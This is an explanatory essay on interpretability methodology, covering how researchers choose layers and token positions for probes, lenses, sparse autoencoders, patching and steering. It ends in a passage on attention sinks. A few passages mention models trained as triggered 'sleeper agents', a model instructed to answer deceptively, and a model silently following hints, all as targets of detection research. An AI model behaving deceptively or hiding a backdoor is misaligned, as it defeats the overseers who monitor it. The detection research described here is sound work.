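# Choosing which layers and tokens to study in neural network interpretability

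## The choices made before looking inside a model

Interpretability research studies how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers it computes along the way. A language model reading one page of text computes tens of thousands of vectors, each with thousands of entries, but a study may examine very few of them, such as those from one layer out of forty and one word out of five hundred. The set of vectors that a study examines is its unit of analysis. Researchers define it by choosing which layers, which positions in the text, and which kinds of token to include. They make these choices before they have any results, and the choices limit what they can find, because a concept that shows up clearly in one place may be absent from another.

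### The grid of layers and tokens

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and many image classifiers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which for text are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which outputs one vector per token. These vectors form a grid, with layers on one axis and token positions on the other. Each cell holds one activation, the vector the model has computed for one token at one layer.

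A layer does not replace the vector below it. It adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running total as the residual stream, a channel through which all the layers communicate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write each layer as two additions, which for the token at position $t$ come to

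$$h_\ell^t = h_{\ell-1}^t + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell^t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell^t$$

Here $h_\ell^t$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Only attention moves information from one token's column of the grid to another's. For every token, each attention head computes weights over the tokens available to it and adds a weighted mixture of information from their vectors. After twenty layers, the vector above the word "bank" is a sum of 41 terms (the starting vector, twenty attention outputs and twenty MLP outputs), and much of it may have little to do with banks. Elhage and colleagues suspect that part of the stream is often reserved for information about other tokens.

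Most language models use causal masking, which sets each token's attention weight on every later token to zero. The token at position 60 therefore receives information only from positions 1 to 60. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that, as a result, only the last position has access to the whole input. Standard vision transformers have no such mask, so every token can attend to every other.

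Some columns don't represent a piece of content. Many language models put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before any text. Chat models surround each message with template tokens, which mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In a vision transformer, most columns are patch tokens, one for each small square of the image. There is often also a class token (CLS), which is trained to represent the whole image. Some models also have register tokens, which have no input content and give the model extra room for computation. "Summary token" is a broader term for any token whose activation gathers information about a longer stretch of input, whether a designer added it for that purpose or it is an ordinary full stop that acquired that function during training. A few tokens, often the first, are attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention although they carry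 little content.

### One prompt, 20,000 vectors

A language model with 40 layers processing a 500-token prompt gives a grid of 20,000 cells, one for each layer at each token. Counting the attention and MLP outputs inside each layer as well would triple that number. A researcher wants to detect dangerous requests. In this prompt, the request occupies tokens 201 to 230, a full stop follows at token 231, and a later sentence explains that the request is for a novel. The researcher trains a classifier on the last token at layer 20, which uses only one of the 20,000 cells.

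That cell can hold information about both the request and the novel, since twenty attention layers could have moved it there. We can't tell from the architecture alone whether they did, because that depends on the particular model.

If the classifier instead reads the first token, and that is a BOS token, it can only guess, because causal masking makes the token's vector at each layer the same for every prompt. The model may still depend heavily on that token if it is an attention sink. The full stop at position 231 is a better choice because it can attend to the request, but the novel comes later, so its vector contains no information about it. A full stop at position 60 comes too early to carry information about either.

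Averaging all 500 vectors at layer 20 is one way of combining tokens, known as pooling. It includes every token but dilutes the contribution of each. The thirty tokens of the request make up 6 per cent of the average. In a prompt ten times as long they would make up 0.6 per cent, so the same request gives a weaker reading just because more text surrounds it. A few tokens with abnormally large vectors can also dominate the average.

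The model predicts its next token from one vector in the top row of the grid, the layer-40 vector at position 500. The other 499 vectors in that row don't affect the reply, because attention in layer 40 takes its input from layer 39. A classifier might still extract a good deal of information from those 499 vectors.

### Tools for reading and for changing activations

The classifier in this example is a probe, a small model that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. The usual kind is a linear probe, which multiplies the activation by learned weights, adds a constant and turns the result into a label. It learns the weights from labeled examples. A lens translates an intermediate activation into words from the model's vocabulary and needs no labeled examples. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the model's own output matrix to a middle layer as if the computation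 had stopped there. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which also needs no labels, is a separate network that rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions selected from a large learned set. Researchers interpret these directions, called features, by looking at the inputs that activate them.

Other tools interfere with the computation. Ablation removes part of an activation to see what changes in the model's behaviour. If a probe's weights point along a direction $w$, then

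$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

takes out exactly the component the probe reads. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. One might run a model on "The capital of France is", save the layer-20 vector above "France", run the model again on "The capital of Italy is", overwrite the vector above "Italy" with the saved one, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Steering adds a direction to an activation, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common recipe for $v$ is the average activation on texts that show some behaviour, minus the average on texts that do not.

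Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, describe such interventions with a measure from causal statistics, the indirect effect:

$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Here $m$ is a score of the output on input $x$, $z$ is the part of the network under study, $z_1$ is its natural value and $z_2$ is the value the researcher substitutes. The formula does not specify which part of the network $z$ should be. Barez and colleagues note that researchers must choose the layer, component and token position before patching, and that this may confound the analysis.

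### Decodable, used, and convenient to read

A probe that scores 95 per cent at some site shows, given sensible controls, that the information is decodable there, but not that the model uses it there. Elhage and colleagues explain that whatever a layer writes into the residual stream stays until another layer deletes it, so an activation may contain much information that no later layer uses. Whether the site is suitable for monitoring the model in operation is a separate question.

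Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between causality and decodability inside one small vision transformer. They trained a 12-layer model to count one to ten black shapes on an otherwise empty grid, which it learned to do without error. They then patched activations between runs on paired images, such as one with objects A and B and one with A alone. Copying the class token from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2 only in the final layers, although probes could read the count from that token with over 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers.

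Object A gave the opposite result. In the middle layers, copying its activation from one image to the other changed the answer to 2, even though probes recovered the count poorly there. Copying should have had no effect, because the object appears in both images. In the final layers, probes exceeded 90 per cent accuracy, but copying had no effect. A researcher using only probes would have located the count in the middle-layer class token and the final-layer image patches, where copying activations does not change the answer.

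Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention in the middle layers is still moving the count from the image patches to the class token, so later layers keep overwriting whatever the experimenter pastes in. The task is artificial, and the patching covered 20 image pairs. But the finding that the final image patches have no effect hardly needs statistics. If a model takes its answer from the class token, then by the last layer the information in the image patches can no longer reach the output, just as in the top row of the language model's grid.

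Steering studies have found the same gap. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen2.5-Omni, a 28-layer model that takes text, sound and images. Probes trained on sound and images identified the emotion of a text best at layer 27, the last layer (numbering starts at 0). Adding a "joy" direction at that layer raised the joy that a separate classifier found in the model's replies by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than a random direction did. Adding it at four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55, so the paper's headline figure, a 26-fold gap, compares four layers with one. Layer 18 alone gave an increase of 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27, but the test used thirty prompts and the confidence interval just reaches zero. The token positions also differed, since the probes read an average over all tokens while the steering acted on the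 end of the prompt and on each generated token. The mismatch between the best layers for reading and steering looks real but smaller than the headline figure. The order of those layers also varies, since in one of the other two models the best layer for reading came before the best layer for steering.

Even at the right layer and token, the features that a probe detects are not necessarily the ones that most affect the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe at the final prompt token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used an SAE to split the activation into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Ablating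 shared features flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were ablated, compared with 6 per cent for features only on the probe's list and 1 per cent for random features. Over five repeats, the gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower, at 10.5 per cent against 5.9.

The last prompt token suits monitoring because it exists in every input, takes little compute to read and is available before the model replies. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector uses a question such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. It averages the final-token activations for each answer, subtracts one average from the other, and scores new prompts along the resulting direction. The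 scores separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a random triggered prompt outscores a random untriggered one more than 99 times in 100. The detector can work even if the model doesn't use that direction for anything, which is why Barez and colleagues consider it a misuse of probing to judge a model's safety from probe results.

Convenience also affects where in a model researchers look. Earlier work had found that probes for this task peaked around layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, but Tiwari and colleagues used layer 20, which had a ready-made SAE. A difference of one layer probably matters little, but a researcher whose concept peaked far from any published SAE would face a harder choice between the peak layer and a layer with an SAE.

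### Methods without labels still need a site

Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should find, but they still choose which part of the model to train it on. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, all of them on the residual stream at the middle layer. They chose the residual stream because it takes less compute to work with than the MLP layer and should in theory reduce the problem of features spread across several layers. They chose the middle of the model because it seemed likely to contain interesting, abstract features. They found highly abstract features there, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to pictures as well as text. These results are good evidence about the middle layer but weaker evidence about the model's concepts in general, since the researchers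 chose the site expecting to find such features.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, at three locations in each layer. Most of these SAEs cover only one location, so a user still has to choose which to study. The largest single-layer SAEs, with about a million features, are available only for the residual stream at four depths (25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the way through the model).

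The choice of tokens is also part of the training set-up. For its GPT-2 experiments, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) took activations from layer 6 of 12, cut each text after 128 tokens, kept the special tokens and left out the padding used to fill short texts. The SAE training data therefore contained no activations from later positions. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. It trains one SAE on the masked positions and another on the unmasked ones to isolate the effect of masking on the features.

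A network can also be divided up in ways other than by layer and token. Mueller and colleagues compare single neurons (one entry of a vector), attention heads, directions and larger subspaces, and many researchers look for circuits, sets of components that together carry out a computation. This choice can also determine what researchers find. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out that if an activation were a plain sum of one vector per concept, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same encoding, so an analysis that relies on this assumption cannot show who is chasing whom. Researchers who study any of these units still have to choose a layer and a token, because a neuron or a direction belongs to some layer and takes a separate value at every token position, and a circuit is made of such parts.

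## How the choice of layer changes what is found

A concept that is easy to read at one layer may be hard to read ten layers later. The usual advice to look in the middle of the model works fairly well on average, but it fails for some models and some concepts.

### From the input word to the output word

At the bottom of a language model, the vector at a word's position contains little more than the identity of that word. At the top, a single matrix multiplication turns the vector into scores for the next token. In a text that begins "The pianist who taught my sister was born in", for example, the vector at "in" starts as the model's entry for that word and has to end up favouring places or years. Anything the model computes about the pianist is most likely to be readable in the layers between.

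Late layers shift towards predicting the next token partly because the output matrix is fixed, so the vector must reach a form that this matrix can use. Higher layers also have fewer rounds of attention left to carry information to later tokens, and after the last round the vector is used only to predict the next token. Older information can still remain in late layers. For example, Wang and colleagues could read emotion best at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni.

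Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured how much performance researchers lose by defaulting to the last layer. They used each layer's output to represent whole texts and scored the results on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, covering classification, clustering and reranking (sorting texts by relevance). The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token, and BERT, which reads in both directions to fill in masked words. They also included Mamba, which carries information along the text in a running state instead of using attention, and LLM2Vec models, which are language models converted to attend in both directions. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

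Part of that advantage comes from picking the best of two dozen layers after seeing their scores. That layer will usually beat any single layer chosen in advance, even if all the layers are equally good. Chance could plausibly explain a gap of 2 points, but is unlikely to explain one of 16 points averaged over 32 tasks. The tasks mostly test for a general sense of what a text is about, so the results don't show where a model represents something narrower, such as an intention to deceive.

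Skean and colleagues connect the result to compression. For one prompt, let $Z$ be the matrix with one row per token, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, which measure how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each main direction. The entropy is

$$S_1(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The entropy is 0 if the vectors all lie along one direction and $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ if they spread evenly over 100 directions. In models that predict the next token, entropy dips markedly in the middle layers, while in BERT it changes less. Image transformers that generate a picture piece by piece show the same dip, which suggests that the training objective matters more than the type of data. The next section covers a possible reason for the dip, based on a three-phase account of depth.

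This does not fully explain the benchmark scores. According to the paper's own theory, too much compression makes prompts harder to tell apart, yet the middle layers are both compressed and good at the tasks. The paper's explanation is that these layers discard noise and keep what matters. That may be right, but entropy alone cannot distinguish noise from information.

### A perfect score at layer 0

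Before the first round of attention, each vector depends only on its own token and, in some models, on its position. Researchers often call these vectors layer 0. A probe that scores 100 per cent there shows that word identity is enough to solve the task without any of the network's later computation.

Suppose a researcher collects sentences that express doubt and sentences that express certainty, averages the token vectors of each sentence, and trains a probe at every layer. Accuracy is 100 per cent at layer 0, 100 at layer 16 and 97 at layer 32. If every doubtful sentence contains "perhaps" or "might", the probe can reach these scores just by detecting those words, which were already in the input. The score at layer 16 is therefore no evidence that the model represents doubt there, although the model may well do so.

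A better dataset uses the same words in both classes. The token vectors of "The lock was not broken and the door was open" and "The lock was broken and the door was not open" have the same average at layer 0, so a probe trained on that average to detect whether the lock was broken performs at chance. If accuracy rises from 50 per cent at layer 0 to 90 per cent at layer 14, the model has combined the words in some way by layer 14. The increase over layer 0 is therefore more informative than the accuracy alone.

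Layer 0 can make a task look harder than it is. If the probe reads the last token, and every prompt ends in the same template token, the layer-0 vector is the same for every prompt and the probe scores 50 per cent on any balanced two-class dataset. One round of attention can then copy information about a word such as "perhaps" into the last position, so the probe's accuracy can jump at layer 1 or 2 without any sophisticated processing. A fairer baseline is the average of the layer-0 vectors over the whole prompt, or a classifier that only counts words.

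SAE features give some idea of how many layers word-level information extends through. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million features from six models for those that respond to a single word and its variants. In GPT-2 small, 91 per cent of these features were in layer 0. The main directions of the SAE's features also changed sharply between layers 0 and 1, with an alignment of 0.26, where 1 means identical, compared with more than 0.9 between later adjacent layers. In the Gemma models, the single-word features were spread over roughly layers 0 to 4. The same early layer may therefore mostly encode words in one model but not in another.

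Abstract concepts can also have a strong word-level component. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, compared activations for texts with and without a given concept, layer by layer. Credibility was sometimes distinguishable in the first or second layer, presumably because credible and dubious texts use different words. A direct test did not confirm this explanation, because the directions separating the two groups, in both shallow and deep layers, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with the embeddings of relevant words such as "reliable". Henry's "layer 0" is the output of the first transformer layer, after one round of attention, so it does not isolate word identity.

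### Reading a layer in words

A lens also gives different results at different depths, for reasons that follow from how it works. In symbols, the logit lens reads an activation $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$ with the model's final normalization and its output matrix $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{logit\ lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The logit lens converts the activations at layer $\ell$ into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It assumes that a direction means the same thing at layer $\ell$ as at the last layer, which is roughly true near the top of the model but often false lower down. The tuned lens corrects for the difference by learning a separate linear translation for each layer.

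Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which derives its translation from the model's own computation. If an activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes slightly, the final-layer vectors at position $t$ and at all later positions change as well. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that records how much each entry of a final vector moves when each entry of the earlier one does. The lens averages these matrices:

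$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\;t,\;u \ge t}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h_L^{u}}{\partial h_\ell^{t}}$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. The average runs over starting positions $t$, present and later positions $u$, and 1,000 prompts $p$ that resemble pretraining data. For a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, this gives one matrix of about 17 million numbers per layer. The lens then translates the activation before applying the output matrix:

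$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens again.

Including later positions matters because a model often computes information before using it. In a biography, the activations at "Chopin" might already represent "piano", although the next word is likely to be "was". The logit lens estimates the next word from an activation, while the Jacobian lens identifies words the activation tends to make the model produce now or later. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to one context, such as a prompt that asks for Chopin's instrument.

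The lens is most readable in the intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues report that its readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, and that they switch to the predicted next token in the last few layers. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", it only counted, but in the intermediate layers the lens showed words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done". A researcher looking only at the last few layers would have seen little besides the next number.

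Why does it fail in early layers? Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, examined this in Qwen3-8B. Write $f$ for the mapping from an activation to the average of the present and later final-layer vectors. If the activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear approximation to $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

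The lens is based on two false assumptions, that activations are Gaussian and that the remaining layers are linear. The errors from both grew with distance from the last layer, so the lens was least accurate in the earliest layers.

The average also hides large differences between positions. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of starting and target positions, and found that a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. In later layers, many of the largest values came from a position's effect on its own next token, which fits the turn towards output described above. Keeping only the largest 20 per cent of pairs raised the average score for recovering intermediate concepts from 18.7 to 22.1, but keeping only 1 per cent lowered it to 16.5. The score counts the combinations of layer and position where the concept is among the lens's top ten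 words. It does not penalise listing the concept where the model isn't using it. On multi-step reasoning problems, the filtered lens scored slightly worse than the original.

One attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens failed. An independent researcher implemented it on GPT-2 small and medium and tested how well each lens recovered the model's top next-token prediction on 60 new prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead, which should be its strength. A simple coding error is unlikely, because the implementation reproduced the logit lens exactly when $J_\ell$ was set to the identity.

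GPT-2 may be an unfavourable model for testing the Jacobian lens because the logit lens works unusually well there. The researcher also fitted the Jacobian lens on at most 150 text sequences instead of 1,000 prompts. Both tests scored words that actually follow in the text, but the Jacobian lens is mainly attractive because it can reveal concepts the model never writes. I take the result as evidence that it does not improve on the logit lens in every model. Leaving out the first 32 token positions when fitting the Jacobian lens improved its typical early-layer rank for the correct word from about 8,300 to about 400, though it still did worse than the logit lens.

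Results on larger models are more encouraging. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) applies the lens in reverse to three reasoning models. It translates words that express doubt or certainty into directions at an intermediate layer, then measures how strongly activations point towards doubt. Combined with the entropy of the model's predictions, this measure predicted wrong answers better than established methods on four benchmarks. Adding the directions to the activations made the models hesitate even over simple questions. The combined score doesn't isolate what the lens contributes, but the intervention suggests that the directions affect behaviour. The method still requires choosing a layer, because the same word gives a different direction at each one.

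A public review of the original paper, commissioned by Anthropic, found the interventions on unspoken intermediate steps convincing but concluded that the lens probably misses some concepts and produces false positives. For example, the lens can only name concepts that fit a single vocabulary token. The review also found that most of the lens's measured advantage over the logit lens came from counting effects on later tokens. A separate test used the lens to detect whether Qwen2.5-7B was silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746 and a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.690, a smaller lead than the tester had required in advance.

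### Ways to choose a layer

The simplest way to choose a layer is to fix its relative depth before seeing any results. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs at the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, and other SAE researchers commonly use a layer about three-quarters of the way up. This takes little compute and prevents researchers from trying layers until one gives the result they want. But it assumes that layers at the same relative depth play the same role in different models.

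A sweep tests that assumption. The researcher trains a probe at every layer, picks the layer that scores best on held-out examples, and reports its accuracy on a third set, because choosing the highest score biases it upwards. Sweeps often produce near-ties. With 200 held-out examples and accuracy around 90 per cent, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so scores of 90, 91 and 92 at three layers don't identify a best one. Sweeps also need labelled examples of the concept, and for SAEs they need a separate SAE at every layer. Researchers also run sweeps for activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

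Even a well-run sweep finds only the layer where the concept is easiest to read. To learn where the concept matters, one can change the activations at each layer and compare the effects, but the answer depends on which effect one measures. Cho and colleagues deleted single-word features from Gemma-2-2B and measured how far the model's score for that word fell. With one set of SAEs, the drop averaged 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. When they instead measured disruption to later layers, early deletions caused about seven times as much as late ones.

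The SAE used for the test can also change the result. With Google's GemmaScope SAEs on the two Gemma-2 models, 62 to 71 per cent of deleted words stayed near their previous rank in a logit-lens readout at the same layer. With the LlamaScope SAEs, the figure was 96 to 98 per cent, possibly because other features made up for the loss. The LlamaScope SAEs are for different base models, Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model, so the difference may come partly from the models.

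Henry hoped to predict the best layer for intervention from probing data, on the theory that a concept takes shape over a range of layers and that removing it halfway through would suppress it with the least damage to other abilities. The prediction failed. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, the concept's direction persisted through all the later layers, so removing it worked about equally well at any of them, and the damage was smallest near the end. Qwen and Gemma were more sensitive to the layer. These models are newer and also encode position differently, so it's hard to say what causes the difference.

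Researchers can also study several layers together. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one shared set of features for many layers, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. RouteSAE trains a small router to choose a layer for every token and passes the selected activation to a single shared SAE. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested RouteSAE on layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and found that the router chose layer 3 for 99.4 per cent of tokens, so RouteSAE was in practice a single-layer SAE. This happened because its training rewards accurate reconstruction, and layer 3's activations were the easiest to reconstruct.

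ScopeSAE, their alternative, chooses the layer that matters most for predicting the next token. For token $t$ at layer $\ell$, it computes

$$s_\ell^{(t)} = \left\langle \nabla_{h_\ell^{(t)}} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}),\; h_\ell^{(t)} \right\rangle$$

Each layer's score estimates how much the log-probability of the next token would fall if that layer's activation were set to zero. For each token, the activation is taken from the layer with the highest score, and one SAE is trained on all the selected activations. The selections were spread over all nine layers, with 15 per cent at layer 3 and 18 per cent at layer 11. The method requires one extra backward pass through the model.

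The resulting SAE had 5,319 features that met the criteria for interpretability, compared with 2,916 for a standard SAE at layer 11. Zeng and colleagues checked 100 features and found that 87 still drew all their activations from a single layer. Surprisingly, replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions improved its next-token predictions. They attribute this to the SAE removing parts of the activation that don't help the prediction. The improvement persists when the model's own top guess determines the layer, so it doesn't depend on knowing the correct next token.

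Better predictions are not clearly an advantage for interpretability. The reconstructions were further from the original activations than the standard SAE's (an error of 0.24 against 0.13) and changed the model's output distribution about four and a half times as much. An SAE that makes the model behave somewhat differently should be interpreted with care if the goal is to understand the original model.

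The selection rule has two further problems. First, ScopeSAE rescales the scores across layers to keep differences in gradient size from biasing the choice. But it subtracts the same mean from every layer's score and divides by the same standard deviation, which leaves the ranking of the layers unchanged and so cannot correct any such bias. Second, the rule favours information that affects the next token. A plan that the model holds for a later sentence may have almost no effect on the next word, so ScopeSAE could skip the layer where the plan is easiest to find.

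### How well "use the middle" holds up

Henry's measurements allow a fairly direct test of the rule. They cover 35 models and seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. For two groups of texts $A$ and $B$, one with the concept and one without, the separation at layer $\ell$ is

$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_A^{(\ell)} - \bar h_B^{(\ell)} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B^{(\ell)}\right)}}$$

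The score divides the distance between the groups' average activations by a measure of the spread within the groups. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the main peaks for five of the seven concepts fell between layers 21 and 25. Negation peaked at layer 13 and credibility at layer 45. Always using layer 24 would have worked well for five of the seven concepts but badly for credibility.

Many of the curves had more than one peak. A "concept allocation zone" is the stretch of layers around a peak, from one low point of the curve to the next. Each concept had an average of 2.2 zones per model, but this average depends on how small a bump counts as a peak. In GPT-2 XL, lowering the threshold from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent of the curve's maximum raised the total from 7 zones to 10. The larger double peaks are harder to dismiss as artefacts of the threshold. In Pythia-1.4B, the curve for temporal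 order peaked at 17 and 50 per cent of the depth, and ablating the concept's direction reduced the separation by 46.5 per cent in the shallow zone and 77.5 per cent in the deep one.

The two peaks of a curve also usually corresponded to different directions. Across 34 cases, the average cosine similarity between these directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. A probe trained at the shallow peak would therefore probably work poorly at the deep one, even though both peaks have the same label. A researcher who reports only the highest peak may describe one of two distinct representations as the model's concept of negation.

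It is unclear whether concepts appear in the same order in every model. The first version of Henry's paper, from May 2026, reported that they do, with a median rank correlation of 0.47 and positive values in all 26 models, but the second version, from August, retracts this. The median is 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, with the current definition of a concept's main zone, and 0.43 if the main zone is defined by the tallest peak. The data are consistent with some shared order, but the result depends too much on the definition to be a good basis for choosing layers in a new model.

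*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with steering experiments on a wider range of models, up to 36 from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method tested, the task vector, takes the activation from a prompt with five worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and pastes it into a prompt with no examples. If the vector captures the task, the model should perform as though it had seen the examples. Earlier work had reported that this works best in early and middle layers.

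Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer and found that the best one varied widely between models and tasks. Even at the best layer, task vectors recovered at least 90 per cent of the five-example performance in only 35 per cent of model-task combinations. Average performance across layers was much lower than peak performance, so a fixed choice would often have missed the layers that worked. Some models responded poorly at every layer, so choosing a different layer would not have helped.

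Results with the logit lens also vary between models. A steering method called DoLa compares the model's predictions at the last layer with those at an earlier one, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges gradually across layers. It raised Llama 7B's accuracy on one measure of the TruthfulQA benchmark from 26 to 32 per cent, but left Llama 3 8B at 32 and lowered Qwen 2 7B from 39 to 37. In the models examined layer by layer, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tended to be low in early layers and then jump at the same layer, so comparison with an earlier layer did little to separate them. Gemma 2 9B instead gave its top token a probability close to 100 per cent even in early layers. None of the architectural differences tested explained the variation.

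In some larger models, probe performance may peak at two depths rather than one. In an informal series of probing experiments on relations between two words and analogies between four, performance peaked once in the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B but twice in the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, at layers 12 to 16 and 25 to 33. Both peaks come before layer 40, so a researcher who probed only the middle of the model would have missed them. Qwen-2.5-72B also had two peaks, but DeepSeek-V2.5 did not. The same experiments also probed the last word of about a hundred words of filler placed after the relevant words. The information was still readable there, but it peaked at deeper layers, so the best layer also depends on which token is probed.

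## Attention sinks and massive activations in language models

In the middle layers of many language models, one or two tokens have activation vectors hundreds or thousands of times longer than those of other tokens. These tokens, usually including the first, carry little content but receive much of the attention. They may dominate the results when a researcher averages activations, measures their entropy or trains an SAE on them.

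### Why attention needs somewhere to go

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. Comparing the query of token $i$ with the key of token $j$ gives a score $s_{ij}$. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

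An attention head's weights are all positive and add up to 1, so it can't give every token a weight of zero, even when the text contains nothing relevant to the head.

Suppose a head attends to opening brackets, and the text consists of a BOS token and 100 other tokens, none of them a bracket. If every score is 0, each token gets about 1 per cent of the weight, and the head adds the average of 101 unrelated value vectors to the residual stream. If the BOS token scores 8 instead, it gets 97 per cent of the weight, because $e^8$ is about 2,981. If its value vector is also close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. If a bracket that scores 12 then replaces one of the other tokens, it gets 98 per cent of the weight, and the head adds mostly the bracket's value vector.

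In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the BOS token. In their example, the BOS token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest.

Attention sinks are very common. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often receives the highest attention in 98 per cent of heads. Barbero and colleagues report that almost 80 per cent of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B goes to the BOS token. Separately, they report that 80 per cent of heads have a strong sink, meaning that the head gives the first token an average weight of at least 0.3.

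The first token is a convenient sink because causal masking lets every later token attend to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes that any ordinary word in first position can become a sink, not just a BOS token. Barbero and colleagues found that sinks form regardless of how the training data include the BOS token.

### How early layers write the large values

Sinks usually coincide with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of a few tokens' vectors. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these values through Llama and Qwen models. At first, the affected token's vector is about as long as any other. Then one or two early blocks, mainly feed-forward ones, add huge values to a few of its entries. Later layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those entries, so the huge values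 persist in the residual stream until a few late blocks cancel them with values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the large values appear in layer 2 and disappear in layer 31. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36, they appear in layer 7 and disappear in layers 35 and 36.

A feed-forward block can produce such extreme values because it multiplies two readings of the same input. In Llama 2 7B, its output in an affected entry $k$ is approximately

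$$F_k(\tilde h) \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

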